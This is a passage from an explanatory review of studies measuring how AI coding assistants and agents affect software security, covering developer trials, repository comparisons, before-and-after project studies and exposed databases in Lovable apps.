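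The paper also claims that Gemini cannot fully replace programming experience, because experience had a significant effect and Gemini did not. But its figures for experience are inconsistent. The text first reports that one standard deviation more experience, or about five years, multiplied the odds of passing a check by 1.43. Later in the same paragraph it reports a 23% increase, which matches the 1.23 in the results table.

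The 1.23 is more likely to be correct, since it agrees with the standard error and p-value in the table. The 1.43 appears with a statement that developers of average experience passed 30% of the checks, but every group passed more than that, and the overall average was 41%. The text and the table also give slightly different figures for the effect of security experience. The text may contain figures left over from an earlier version of the analysis.

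The lower figure for paid Gemini, an odds ratio of 1.54, makes the claim about experience look doubtful, because the model would predict about the same ratio for ten extra years of programming. Both estimates are imprecise, and experienced developers may differ from others in ways that the model doesn't include. Still, these results give no reason to think that experience mattered more than the paid tool.

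### Developers whose code did not work

Jost and colleagues scored only the submissions that worked: 47 of 53 without AI, 41 with free Gemini and 50 with paid Gemini. As with the contest programs, leaving out the failures can distort the comparison. If the 12 developers who failed with free Gemini were the least skilled in their group, the remaining 41 are more skilled on average than the full group was, and the effect of their skill could be mistaken for an effect of free Gemini.

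Egli and Balebako recommend planning for such losses by collecting more samples than the analysis needs. That keeps the groups large, but it doesn't help if the people missing from one group differ from those missing from another.

Counting successes among all 53 developers in each group avoids the problem. Without AI, 28 developers produced a working website with secure password storage, compared with 34 using free Gemini and 40 using paid Gemini. These counts are also closer to what a shop owner wants to know before hiring a freelancer, because he needs a login page that works as well as one that is secure.

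Jost and colleagues do not explain how they assigned developers to groups, or whether the assignment was random, so the groups may have differed in other ways too. The groups were similar in age and experience, which makes this less of a concern.

The results also depend on the request for security, which every participant received. The earlier password studies suggest that a freelancer without AI would write a less secure page if the client didn't mention security, and one with AI might too. One participant reported that Gemini's first answers stored passwords in plain text. The trial does not show which group's security would suffer more without the request, so its results apply best to clients who ask for security.

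### When every program is insecure

In a trial by Mousavi and colleagues, 44 professional developers each did one Java task with GitHub Copilot, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o model, and another without it. One task was to set up an encrypted connection to a server. The other was to let a program read a user's Gmail account with the user's permission, through a system called OAuth.

No solution was fully secure, with or without Copilot. In the connection task, for example, nobody checked that the server's certificate belonged to the intended server, so an attacker with a certificate for another site could have intercepted the traffic. Nineteen of the 22 solutions written without Copilot and 18 of the 22 written with it used an outdated version of the encryption protocol or left the version unspecified.

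The failure rate was 100% in both groups, so AI could not have raised it. AI could still have added more flaws to individual programs, but the counts for separate flaws were almost the same in both groups. Mousavi and colleagues conclude that Copilot added no security risk in their setting.

That comparison is fair for a program that the developer would have finished anyway. In the Gmail task, however, 20 of 22 developers with Copilot got their program to work, compared with 10 of 22 without it. All the working programs were insecure, so Copilot doubled the number of insecure programs that someone could use. Whether the extra ten added risk depends on what would have happened without Copilot. They count as substituted code if a colleague would have finished them, and as additional code if the company would have given up.

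### Whether AI makes developers overconfident

Perry and colleagues found that, on every task, people with an assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without one did, although their answers were usually less secure. Those who trusted the assistant most tended to write the least secure answers. In the folder task, the average trust rating was 4.0 among people with insecure answers and 1.5 among those with secure answers. People who trust an assistant may check its work less, or people who know more about security may both write safer code and have better reasons to doubt the assistant.

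In the Gemini trial, developers with AI were only slightly more confident in the security of their own work. Their average ratings on a seven-point scale were 5.41 with free Gemini and 5.48 with paid Gemini, compared with 5.23 for developers without AI. The small increase may well have been justified, since the security scores rose in the same order. The developers without AI were already far too confident, because their working submissions had about three of the five flaws.

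Mousavi and colleagues found similar overconfidence with and without Copilot. None of the 88 solutions was secure, but developers disagreed that they had solved the task securely after only 8 of the 44 tasks done without Copilot and 3 of the 44 done with it. The difference was in the same direction as Perry's result but was not statistically significant. On present evidence, developers overrate the security of their code whether or not they use AI, and it is unclear how much AI adds to this.

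Overconfidence matters most after a trial has ended, because a freelancer who thinks her page is secure will probably not ask anyone to review it. A trial that scores the page when she hands it in does not measure that effect.

### Control groups that use AI anyway

Keeping developers away from AI is becoming difficult. Only one of the 159 developers in the Gemini trial said they normally used no AI tools. A developer in the pilot study quit on learning that AI was not allowed, so Jost and colleagues did not tell later participants that the study was about AI. Even so, they had to exclude 7 people from the control group for using AI, out of 60 who had completed the task. They could not check whether the others had told the truth about their AI use.

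They also excluded 14 people from the free Gemini group and 9 from the paid group for using a different AI tool or none. Mousavi and colleagues recorded participants' screens but still excluded 5 of 49 developers for breaking the rules, for example by apparently using AI in the task they were meant to do without it.

If developers who secretly use AI stay in the control group, the measured effect shrinks. Suppose that 40% of developers store passwords insecurely without AI and 20% do so with it, a difference of 20 percentage points. If 13% of the control group secretly use AI, that group's rate becomes 0.87 × 40% + 0.13 × 20% = 37.4%, and the measured difference falls to 17.4 points. The 13% figure is realistic because *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), an experiment on other kinds of work, estimated that this share of its control group had used AI.

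Control participants who break the rule against using AI may be the ones who find the task hardest. Excluding them would then make the control group look more skilled than it was, and the researchers can't exclude the matching people from the AI group, because nobody there has to break a rule to use AI. Keeping the rule-breakers in the control group makes any effect of AI look smaller, whereas excluding them can bias the result in either direction.

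Some developers avoid the control group. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, reported this problem in a productivity study. Developers proposed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Between 30% and 50% of them said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Others refused to take part, and one completed none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI group. A drop in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made these problems worse.

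METR concluded that its data no longer gave a reliable estimate of how much AI speeds up work. If researchers set every developer the same task in a security trial, as Jost and colleagues did, developers can't hold tasks back. They may still refuse to take part unless the researchers pay them enough or conceal the trial's purpose.

Even when everyone in a control group obeys the ban on AI, the group is not always the right baseline. A shop owner choosing between building a website with AI and hiring a freelancer should now assume that the freelancer would use AI too, so the relevant comparison for him is between the code his prompts would produce and the code hers would. A control group without AI is still the right baseline for judging how AI tools as a whole have affected the security of substituted code. But 34 of the 47 developers scored in the Gemini trial's control group said they would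 have liked help from an AI, and people forced to work in an unfamiliar way may write worse code than they did before AI existed.

### Coding agents

All of these trials tested assistants that suggest code or answer questions. No randomised trial seems to have measured how coding agents affect the security of developers' code, although agents now do much of the development work. In the closest study, *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional developers and then watched them do security-related tasks with Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. The study had no control group, so it can't show whether the agent made their code more or less secure.

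None of the 15 participants mentioned security requirements in their first prompt, even though some had just explained the relevant risks in the interview. Bappy and colleagues argue that AI shifts security work from writing code to reviewing it. A developer writing a database query may think of SQL injection while typing, but one who asks an agent for a whole feature has to remember it afterwards, often under time pressure. To compensate, some participants had developed habits such as asking the AI at the end whether any security problems remained.

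Asking the assistant for a security review can fix some flaws. After their trial, Mousavi and colleagues went back to the saved Copilot conversations and requested a review in each. Copilot corrected 13 of 14 insecure protocol settings, but it fixed the missing certificate check in only 42% of cases and overlooked several flaws in the Gmail programs.

A trial with agents would need to let developers work as they usually do, including any review they normally ask for. It would also need to count everything the agent adds to the project. Egli and Balebako have published software for comparing people, AI models and the two together on the same tasks, but have so far tried it only on existing human solutions and code from models. One group in the trial should be an agent working alone, because many owners of small shops will use one without hiring a developer.

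## AI-written and human-written code in public repositories

Public repositories on GitHub contain code that developers wrote and kept in their own work, whereas trials show how developers perform on a task that researchers chose. The repositories also hold far more code than any trial could collect. But their developers were not randomly assigned to use AI. Few files are labelled as AI-written or human-written, so researchers first have to work out which code came from an AI.

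### Working out who wrote the code

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used developers' own comments to find AI-written code for *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*. Like Schreiber and Tippe, they searched GitHub for phrases such as "by ChatGPT", with the names of 11 AI tools. The search returned 44,616 files, but many of the comments were about something else, such as a program that sends questions to ChatGPT. The researchers used fixed rules, an AI model and some manual sorting to narrow the set to 19,816 files that contained AI-written code.

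A comment may describe one function or a whole file, so Mao and colleagues used each comment's position and wording to decide which code it covered. They then checked 100 functions and 100 files by hand and found that 87 of the functions and 98 of the files were correctly labelled.

For each piece of AI code, the comparison used up to two pieces of human code from the same project and in the same programming language. The human code had to be of similar length, usually within 20%, and come from nearby folders if possible. It also had to predate the project's first known use of AI and come from a period when the project was no longer growing or shrinking quickly. This is close to a typical baseline, because it shows what people on the same project wrote before they had AI. A little of the human code may still be AI-generated, if someone used a tool earlier without mentioning it.

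In *AI Code in the Wild*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) built a classifier, a program that guesses from a file's text whether an AI wrote it, so that they could include code nobody had labelled. They applied it to changes made from 2022 to mid-2025 in the 1,000 GitHub projects with the most stars (users' public bookmarks), and to more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVE records. The classifier was right 72% of the time on a test set of half AI and half human code.

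The classifier that Wang and colleagues used is probably too inaccurate to measure how much code in public repositories is AI-generated. Its test results imply that it mistakes about 29% of human-written files for AI-generated ones. Wang and colleagues report that 25% of the Java files in the top projects were AI-generated, but at that error rate the classifier would have flagged more than 25% even if people had written every file. Their timeline also puts AI's contribution at 60% or more throughout 2022, although ChatGPT only came out at the end of November that year. The human-written half of the test set dates from 2008 to 2010, so the classifier may partly be detecting modern programming style.

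A more reliable sign of AI use is the author record in Git, a system that stores each change to a project as a "commit". Some AI tools list themselves there as an author or co-author. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, used these records to collect 302,579 AI-authored commits from 6,299 projects. They took a sample of 100 to check by hand, confirmed that 99 were AI-authored and could not check the other.

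These records are good for identifying AI code but poor for identifying human code. A developer who pastes in code from a chatbot usually leaves no trace of it in Git, so a commit without a label may still contain AI code. For this reason, Liu and colleagues did not compare their AI commits with human ones.

### Security alerts in matched code

Mao and colleagues ran CodeQL on the AI code and the matched human code from the same projects. It reported 10.04 alerts per 1,000 lines of AI code and 13.56 per 1,000 lines of human code. However, the most common alerts were about unused code, which rarely helps an attacker. High-risk alerts were almost equally frequent, at 0.514 per 1,000 lines for AI code and 0.52 for human code. By this measure, the AI code was about as secure as the human code.

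An earlier version of the paper gives figures by language, which show larger differences. The table shows high-risk alerts per 1,000 lines.

| Language | AI code | Human code |
|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 4.02 | 1.14 |
| C | 0.904 | 0.420 |
| Python | 0.551 | 0.453 |
| Java | 0.357 | 0.238 |
| C++ | 0.053 | 0.049 |
| C# | 0 | 0 |
| TypeScript | 0.078 | 0.794 |
| Ruby | 0.241 | 1.29 |

The AI code had more high-risk alerts than the human code in five of the eight languages, but the differences in C++ and Python were small. It had 3.5 times as many in JavaScript and a tenth as many in TypeScript. TypeScript is JavaScript with added declarations of each variable's data type, and developers use both for much the same work. Differences between the projects, or a few files with many alerts, therefore seem more likely to explain the gap than AI being much worse than people in one language and much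 better in the other. The Ruby figures probably rest on very few alerts, since every alert in that language was high-risk.

Mao and colleagues also compared the code on more than 50 measures and concluded that AI and human code differ much less in real projects than in laboratory tests. Most of these measures cover properties such as complexity and repetition, so the conclusion is only partly about security. The security results for Java are consistent with it. Cotroneo and colleagues had models rewrite functions from their descriptions, and found security issues 2 to 6.5 times as often in AI-written Java as in human-written Java. In the projects Mao and colleagues studied, high-risk alerts in Java were 1.5 times as frequent in the AI code. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different detectors and units. Mao and colleagues suggest that the differences in real projects are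 small because developers use AI carefully.

### Severity and repeated flaws

Wang and colleagues also compared the severity of the CVE-linked flaws that they attributed to AI and to people. The median score on the standard ten-point scale was 7.00 for AI and 7.10 for people, and the difference was not statistically significant. An attacker could reach 86.8% of the AI flaws over a network, compared with 80.8% of the human ones. Since this part of the study included only code with known flaws, it doesn't show how often AI or people introduce them.

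The classifier's mistakes make the six-point gap hard to interpret. If the mistakes were random, they would mix the two groups and make them look more alike. The real gap would then be wider, about 14 points if AI had written half of the code.

But the classifier's errors may not be random. In its test set, 56% of the AI samples were web and application code, compared with 26% of the human samples. A program that labelled all such code as AI-generated and everything else as human would have been right 65% of the time, not far below the classifier's 72%. Attackers can usually reach web code over a network, so a classifier that tended to label web code as AI-generated could produce this gap even if AI and people made exactly the same security mistakes.

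According to the paper's summary, near-identical insecure templates also recur across unrelated projects because their developers use the same models. This would matter for net risk because an attacker who learned to exploit one copy could use the same attack on many projects. However, the paper does not report how often the templates recur or whether human code is less repetitive. People spread insecure code too, as the Stack Overflow snippets in Android apps show. To show that AI makes this worse, researchers would have to count how often the same flaw appears in AI and human code written for the same purpose.

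### Flaws per commit and per pull request

Liu and colleagues ran Semgrep on each file before and after an AI commit changed it, and counted an issue as new only if it was on a line the commit had changed. They found 22,687 new security issues in 5,142 commits, or 1.7% of the AI commits they checked. The most common type was building a file path in a way that might let an outsider choose the file. In one Microsoft project, Copilot put a user-supplied table name directly into a database query, and the flaw stayed there for several weeks. Other issues were risky coding practices that nobody could yet exploit.

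The AI commits introduced about 1.5 security issues for every one they removed. A growing project usually gains more flaws than it loses, whoever writes the code, so people's commits might have a similar ratio, or a worse one. Liu and colleagues also found that 22.7% of all AI-introduced issues, most of them untidy code, were still in the latest version of the project. Without the same figure for human-written code, it is unclear whether AI's flaws last unusually long.

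Two companies have published widely quoted ratios that compare AI with people. CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025) covers 470 pull requests, which are proposed changes that other developers can review before accepting. The 320 that AI had co-authored averaged 10.83 issues each, compared with 6.45 for the 150 that CodeRabbit treated as human, a ratio of 1.7. These issues include confusing names and bad formatting. CodeRabbit says security issues were "up to 2.74×" as common, presumably the highest ratio for any one type of security issue. The company sells an AI tool that reviews pull requests, and recommends it at the end of the announcement.

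CodeRabbit assumed that people wrote every pull request that showed no sign of AI, but acknowledges that it can't guarantee this. The assumption probably makes the ratio too low. If 30% of the 150 "human" pull requests were unlabelled AI work averaging 10.83 issues each, the other 70% would average about 4.6, and the true ratio would be about 2.4. Differences in length could make the ratio too high. If the AI pull requests were 1.7 times as long as the others, both groups would have about the same number of issues per line.

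GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) looks at secrets that developers leave in public code, such as passwords and the API keys that let programs use online services. GitGuardian sells software that finds these secrets. In 2025, 3.2% of commits that named Claude Code as co-author leaked a secret, compared with a baseline of 1.5%.

The 1.5% baseline is the average across all 1.94 billion public commits in 2025, including those written with AI. Claude Code accounted for only 0.4% of these commits, so leaving them out would hardly change the baseline. Elsewhere, GitGuardian's report compares Claude Code with "human-only commits", but GitGuardian recognises AI use only by the traces it leaves in Git, so this group presumably includes unlabelled AI code.

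Commit length matters more. From April 2025, Claude Code's commits were about twice as long as the others, so a leak rate twice as high per commit could mean roughly the same rate per line. By the end of the year the lengths had evened out, and Claude Code's leak rate had fallen to 13 secrets per 1,000 commits in December, about the same as the human rate. The ratio between the two leak rates is a yearly average that no longer applied by then.

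The 3.2% figure is doubtful because a yearly average cannot be higher than the worst month, and GitGuardian's monthly figures for Claude Code peak at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits (3.1%), in August. The average should be well below that peak, because roughly a quarter of Claude Code's commits that year came in December.

A model can rarely leak a working API key unless someone has given it one or left one where the model can read it. Part of the difference may therefore come from what people build with AI, such as small apps that connect to many online services. Consistent with this, the earlier version of Mao and colleagues' paper found that API keys and tokens were twice as common per line in AI code as in human code from the same projects, while passwords were about 30% less common.

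### What developers delegate, label and merge

Even if all the code in a repository were correctly labeled as AI-written or human-written, the two groups would come from different tasks. Developers choose what to give to an AI, and they may keep the most security-critical work for themselves. Suppose AI and people each leave a flaw in 10% of security-critical files and 1% of routine ones. If half of the human files but only a fifth of the AI files are security-critical, 5.5% of the human files will have a flaw, compared with 2.8% of the AI files. The AI code then looks about twice as safe, even though AI and people have the same flaw rate on each kind of file.

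Some weak evidence suggests that developers divide work in this way. Mao and colleagues found that 62% of commits with AI code came within 30 days before a release, compared with 69% of human commits, which they interpret as caution. Wang and colleagues' classifier labelled a larger share of files with core program logic as AI-generated (34%) than of tests (22%) or configuration and data files (10%), although the paper's summary lists tests among the places where AI is concentrated. The choice of tasks probably makes AI code look safer than it would if people and AI did the same work, but by an unknown amount. Matching code by folder and length reduces this bias but doesn't remove it, since a function that draws a chart can be as long as one that checks a password.

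The effect of labelling is harder to predict. Unlabelled AI code in the human group makes any real difference look smaller, as happens in trials where some of the control group secretly use AI. Mao and colleagues largely avoid this by using older human code, and studies that follow whole projects before and after they adopt an AI tool do not need labels for each piece of code.

The AI code that developers label may also differ from the AI code they don't label. If less experienced developers are more likely to credit an AI, as Schreiber and Tippe suspect, labelled code makes AI look worse than it is. Most of the comments that Mao and colleagues found credit ChatGPT, and none of the code is from after 2025, so much of it must come from models that are now out of date. Their results therefore also make current tools look slightly worse than they are.

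Developers and reviewers also reject some of the AI's worst code before it is merged (accepted into a project), so merged code makes AI look safer than its raw output does. CodeRabbit examined proposed changes, while Mao and colleagues examined code that developers had already added to their projects. This may partly explain why CodeRabbit found a large gap and Mao and colleagues found almost none. Reviewers might well look harder at a change they know an AI wrote. As an invented example, if they removed 60% of the issues in CodeRabbit's AI pull requests and 33% of those in the others, both groups would be left with about 4.3 issues per pull request.

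For a project with reviewers, merged code is the right code to measure because attackers will face it. Comparing merged code leaves out the extra time reviewers may have spent. It is also a poor guide for a shop owner who puts an AI-written login page online without review.

The human code is older, which puts the AI code at a disadvantage in the comparison. As in Cotroneo and colleagues' study, people may already have fixed some of the human code's early flaws, while they have had less time to fix those in the AI code.

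### Flaws that agents copy from nearby code

Human code also affects how secure the AI's code is. Pearce and colleagues found in 2021 that Copilot wrote vulnerable database queries far more often when the same file already contained one. Coding agents can read a whole project, so they have many more examples to copy.

Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, tested whether the existing code in a project affects the security of the code agents write. They chose 20 places in real C and C++ projects where a programmer had once made a memory error and where similar code existed elsewhere in the project. They deleted the code at each place and asked an agent to rewrite it in two versions of the project, one where the similar code contained the necessary safety check and one where it did not. An answer counted as a success if the project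 still built and an input known to trigger the old error no longer did so.

All five models succeeded less often when the nearby code was insecure, by 25 to 49 percentage points and by 35 on average. On the same task, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 91% of attempts with secure code nearby and in 42% with insecure code nearby.

The effect was smaller in another experiment, where the agents had less reason to look at the other code. Three agents each built 96 web applications, either in an otherwise empty project or alongside finished, unrelated applications. On average, the share of new applications that both worked and were secure fell by 3.4 percentage points when the existing applications were insecure and rose by 4.4 when they were secure. Insecure applications made little difference when their flaws were of a kind that could not occur in the new application.

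Reminding agents to follow good security practice helped but did not close the gap between secure and insecure projects. With the reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded every time in the secure C and C++ projects but only 68% of the time in the insecure ones. Telling agents to follow the project's existing style, a common request in real work, widened the gap for all five models.

Lack of knowledge does not seem to be the main cause of the vulnerabilities. When Sun and colleagues asked three of the agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw in about 70% of cases. When the researchers asked why the code was written that way, the explanation in about 76% of cases was that it followed similar code elsewhere in the project. The agents rarely mentioned the problem without being asked.

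The 35-point gap is probably larger than the effect in most everyday work. Sun and colleagues selected tasks where very similar code already existed, and edited that code by hand to make it more or less secure. A real project probably contains both secure and insecure examples, and some new features don't resemble any of its existing code.

Still, the results suggest another reason why Mao and colleagues found so little difference between AI and human code. If an agent imitates the project it works in, its flaw rate will move towards that of the people who wrote the project. The same model could then produce few flaws in a well-kept project and many in a neglected one, and in both cases its code would be about as secure as the human-written code around it. An agent that starts a shop owner's new website in an empty folder has no existing code to imitate.

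Copying also makes it harder to tell how much risk the AI has added. A developer without AI might have copied the same mistake from nearby code, as many freelancers did with insecure password code from the internet. Sun and colleagues tested only agents, so their results don't show whether people copy local flaws just as often. If they do, the agent's copy replaces one that a person would have made. If people notice the missing check more often, the extra copies are an added risk of using the agent, and each one becomes an example for the people and AI tools that write later code.

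## Projects before and after adopting an AI coding tool

Researchers can measure a whole project before and after its developers start using an AI tool, without working out whether a person or the tool wrote each line. This also captures any extra code the developers produce with the tool, which trials with a fixed task mostly miss.

However, a plain before-and-after comparison can be badly misleading. *From Conversation to Contribution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) followed 608 public projects whose developers had saved their AI chats alongside the code. The average number of commits fell from 19.2 a month before the first chat to 7.7 a month afterwards. Most of the projects were young, and many young projects slow down after an initial burst of work, so AI probably didn't cause the whole drop. Separating its effect from the usual slowdown requires a comparison with similar projects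 that did not adopt the tool.

### Subtracting the change that would have happened anyway

Difference-in-differences is a way of using such projects. It needs only four numbers, which are invented here.

| Average warnings per project | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that adopted the tool | 200 | 300 | +100 |
| Similar projects that did not | 180 | 220 | +40 |

The projects without the tool gained 40 warnings, so without it the adopting projects would presumably have gained about 40 too, going from 200 to 240. They reached 300, so the estimated effect of the tool is 60 extra warnings, a 25% increase over 240.

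This assumes parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool, even if they started at different levels. The studies below use logarithms, so they instead assume that both groups would have grown by the same percentage. The projects without the tool grew by 22%. The same growth would have taken the adopting projects to 244, so the estimated effect becomes 23%.

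### 806 projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to Cursor, a code editor whose AI can change many files at once. The researchers searched GitHub for the configuration files that give Cursor standing instructions, and treated the date of a project's first such file as its adoption date. They found 806 projects with at least ten stars that had adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025. They matched these with 1,380 projects that had not adopted it but used the same programming language and were similar in age and recent activity.

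They then fitted a statistical model to all the months without Cursor, used it to predict how each adopting project would have looked in later months without the tool, and compared the predictions with what happened. The number of lines added rose three- to fivefold in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from SonarQube, a static analysis tool, rose by 30%, and complexity, a measure of how hard the code is to follow, rose by just over 41%. Neither fell back during the six months after adoption.

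He and colleagues suspect that many developers tried Cursor, became frustrated and stopped using it, which volunteers on open-source projects can easily do. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company that told its developers to double their output. The company's output jumped by about 12% at adoption and kept growing with use, while people examined less of the code. The brief gain in speed with Cursor may therefore be typical of volunteer projects rather than of AI tools.

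### How many of the warnings concern security

The 30% rise is in all SonarQube warnings, which cover matters such as badly named variables as well as vulnerabilities. In an appendix, He and colleagues sorted a sample of 195,010 warnings into 20 categories. The table shows some of these categories, and its total is the sum of all 20.

| New warnings per project per month | Before Cursor | After Cursor |
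|---|---|---|
| Naming conventions | 12.15 | 33.48 |
| Leftovers such as unused variables | 6.58 | 22.72 |
| Errors in logic | 7.57 | 9.66 |
| Security | 1.78 | 3.76 |
| All 20 categories | 132 | 244 |

Only about 1.3% of new warnings concerned security before adoption, and 1.5% afterwards. The number of new security warnings still more than doubled, which would matter if Cursor were the cause. But this part of the study had no control group and included only the warnings the researchers could still retrieve. He et al. use these results only as a description.

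The security count also leaves out some of the most serious flaws. He and colleagues used the free Community edition of SonarQube, which, according to Sonar's *Feature comparison table*, does not detect injection vulnerabilities. Sonar's *Security related rules* lists SQL injection as one of these vulnerabilities. Cursor could have made SQL injection much more or less common in these projects without changing the number of warnings.

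### Whether warnings grew faster than the code

A bigger project usually has more warnings. He and colleagues ran a further model that accounted for code size, the lines added that month and the previous month's warnings. In this model, 10% more code went with about 8% more warnings, and Cursor itself had no clear effect on warnings (−1%, 95% confidence interval roughly −7% to +6%). Complexity was still 9% higher with Cursor. He and colleagues conclude that projects using Cursor may not produce more warnings than other projects growing at the same speed.

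That reading is reasonable, but the two models are hard to reconcile. The main model also controlled for lines of code, so controlling for size cannot be the only reason the 30% disappeared. The later model estimates the effect within a single month, and small monthly effects could still add up.

The estimated 30% rise in warnings also depends on which version of difference-in-differences is used. He et al. tried two others, and one gave a rise of 18%. The other estimates the effect separately for each month's group of adopters, and it gave a fall of 10%, with a confidence interval from about −30% to +14%. They suggest that this version may have missed a real effect because many of the groups were small. But small groups widen the interval, and even so it doesn't include 30%. The evidence that Cursor increased warnings is therefore weaker than it appears from the 30% estimate alone.

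Even if the growth in code explains the whole increase in warnings, the projects still have more warnings than before. Controlling for size helps show whether Cursor's code is worse per line, but it leaves out the warnings Cursor may have added by making the projects larger.

### Projects that adopted coding agents

In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, published in January 2026, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu did a similar study of coding agents such as Codex, Claude Code and Devin. They dated adoption from a project's first agent-written pull request and included only projects with at least ten such pull requests. They analysed 401 projects with no sign of an earlier AI editor separately from 117 that had already used one. The table shows the estimated effects of adopting an agent.

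| Measure | No earlier AI editor | Earlier AI editor |
|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | +36% | +3% (not significant) |
| Lines added per month | +77% | −6% (not significant) |
| SonarQube warnings | +18% | +19% (not significant) |
| Complexity | +35% | +43% |

The gain in speed lasted longer in the projects new to AI than it had with Cursor. Six months after adoption, these projects were still adding at least 49% more lines than expected.

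The results for projects that had already used an AI editor are much less certain, partly because the researchers found only 73 controls for them. The 95% confidence interval is about −5% to +49% for warnings and −35% to +36% for lines added. Agarwal and colleagues write that the risks to quality persist whether or not a project used AI before. The data support this for complexity. The estimates for warnings are similar in both groups, but the projects that had already used an AI editor might have had no increase.

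In a re-analysis of the same projects, *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) looked for files of instructions for agents, such as a project's coding rules. Among projects new to AI, warnings rose by 24% in those without such files and by 14% in those with them. The difference could easily be chance (p is about 0.4 if the two estimates are treated as independent). Fewer than 4% of the projects with such files had added them before the month they adopted an agent. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues acknowledge that the files may also be a sign of a careful team.

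### Why warnings cannot be divided by lines added

The warning count is a running total of everything SonarQube finds in the project that month, including in code from years ago, while lines added covers only that month's additions. Dividing the 18% rise in warnings by the 77% rise in lines added (1.18 / 1.77 = 0.67) therefore does not show that code written with agents has a third fewer warnings per line.

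Suppose a project has 100,000 lines of code and 1,000 warnings, and its developers add 2,000 lines a month with one warning per 100 lines. Without an agent, it would have 1,120 warnings after six months. With an agent, the developers add 77% more code, or 21,240 lines in six months. If the new code has the same warning rate, the project ends up with 1,212 warnings, 8% more than without the agent. For the total to be 18% higher, the new code must have about 1.5 warnings per 100 lines, 50% more than the old code. Comparing the 18% increase in total warnings directly with the 77% increase in added lines would wrongly suggest that the new code has a third fewer warnings per line.

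In a small project, the same percentages can have the opposite meaning. With everything else the same, a project that starts with 5,000 lines and 50 warnings would have 170 warnings after six months without an agent. With an agent, the total would be 18% higher, or about 201, which means only 0.7 warnings per 100 new lines.

Whether the code got better or worse per line depends on how adoption changed the total amount of code. Both teams collected each project's total lines of code, but they used it as a control variable and did not estimate how adoption affected it. The earlier comparisons of matched AI-written and human-written code give more direct evidence about warnings per line.

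### Whether the control projects are a fair substitute

Nobody can observe how the adopting projects would have developed without the tool. Researchers can check whether the two groups followed similar trends before adoption, and He and colleagues found no significant differences. But a team may start using Cursor because it is about to build a large feature. It would then have added more code and warnings than the control projects even without Cursor, and its past activity would not reveal the plan. The adopting projects were also younger than the controls, at 496 days on average compared with 681, and had about four times as many pull requests. Difference-in-differences allows for different starting levels, but younger and busier projects may also grow faster.

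The assumption is more doubtful in the study of agents, because Agarwal and colleagues found some significant differences in warnings and complexity before adoption. In projects that had already used an AI editor, complexity was unusually high two months before the first pull request from an agent, so something other than the agent may have caused part of the later rise.

Configuration files are an imperfect sign of adoption. A developer may add a Cursor file and abandon the tool a week later, or use Cursor every day without ever adding a file. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found no AI configuration files in 236 of 509 projects that had definitely used agents, so searching for them can miss a lot of AI use. Some projects in He and colleagues' control group may well have used Cursor, which would make its effect look smaller. In projects where the people who edited the Cursor files also made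 at least 80% of the commits, warnings and complexity rose more than in the full sample, as one would expect if Cursor was a cause.

Agarwal and colleagues avoided this problem for agents, because the pull requests show that somebody used one. But they relied on configuration files to decide which projects had used an AI editor earlier, so some of the projects they counted as "new to AI" had probably used it before.

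### Earlier AI tools in the baseline

A control project whose developers never used Cursor probably still contained some unlabelled AI code. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) used a classifier to estimate that AI wrote 30.1% of the Python functions that US developers added to GitHub by December 2024. That month fell in the middle of the period when projects in the Cursor study were adopting the tool. He et al. therefore describe their result as the effect of Cursor compared with current practice, not with no AI.

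Some studies of the first Copilot had a cleaner comparison. When Copilot launched in 2021, it supported Python but not R, another language for working with data. *The Impact of Large Language Models on Open-source Innovation* (2024) used R packages as the control group because their developers had no mainstream AI help until ChatGPT came out in late 2022. He and colleagues report that Copilot led to about 18% more new releases of Python packages. The R packages were close to a human-only baseline. However, the study did not measure security, and nobody can repeat it with today's tools and developers.

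When a project already uses one AI tool, a before-and-after study of a second tool can understate their combined effect. Suppose Cursor raises a project's warnings by 30% and a coding agent later raises them by another 19%. The project then has 55% more warnings than it would have had without either tool, but a study of the agent would correctly report a 19% increase. If the earlier tool had reduced warnings instead, the agent's 19% would overstate the combined effect.

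The 19% figure is enough for a company deciding whether to replace its AI editor with an agent. Measuring the combined effect of the editor and the agent requires a comparison with code written without AI, which has largely disappeared from public projects.

A before-and-after comparison cannot include projects that used AI from the beginning. Fang and colleagues had to exclude 632 of their 1,240 projects because each one's first AI chat was at least as old as its GitHub page.

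## Software that would not have been written without AI

An application built with AI from the start has no earlier, AI-free version to compare it with. If nobody would have written it without AI, every vulnerability in it adds to the total number of vulnerabilities. But AI can also write security fixes that nobody would otherwise have written, and those reduce the total.

### Exposed databases in Lovable applications

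Lovable is an online service that builds web applications from a user's description. One of these applications, Linkable, turns LinkedIn profiles into web pages. In March 2025, Matt Palmer, who worked for the rival service Replit, looked at Linkable. He changed one of the requests his browser was sending and got back the whole table of users, with about 500 email addresses.

This worked because the visitor's browser queries a Lovable application's database directly, using a key that anyone can see. On many other websites, a program on the server receives each request and decides what to return. A Lovable application's only protection is a set of rules inside the database, called row-level security. A typical rule lets a logged-in user read only the rows that carry her own user number. If a table has no such rule, anyone can read every row.

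Palmer and a colleague then wrote a script that opened the homepage of each project in Lovable's public showcase and tried the same trick on its database requests. According to Palmer's *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (2025), 170 of the 1,645 projects (10.3%) had inadequate rules. The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and API keys.

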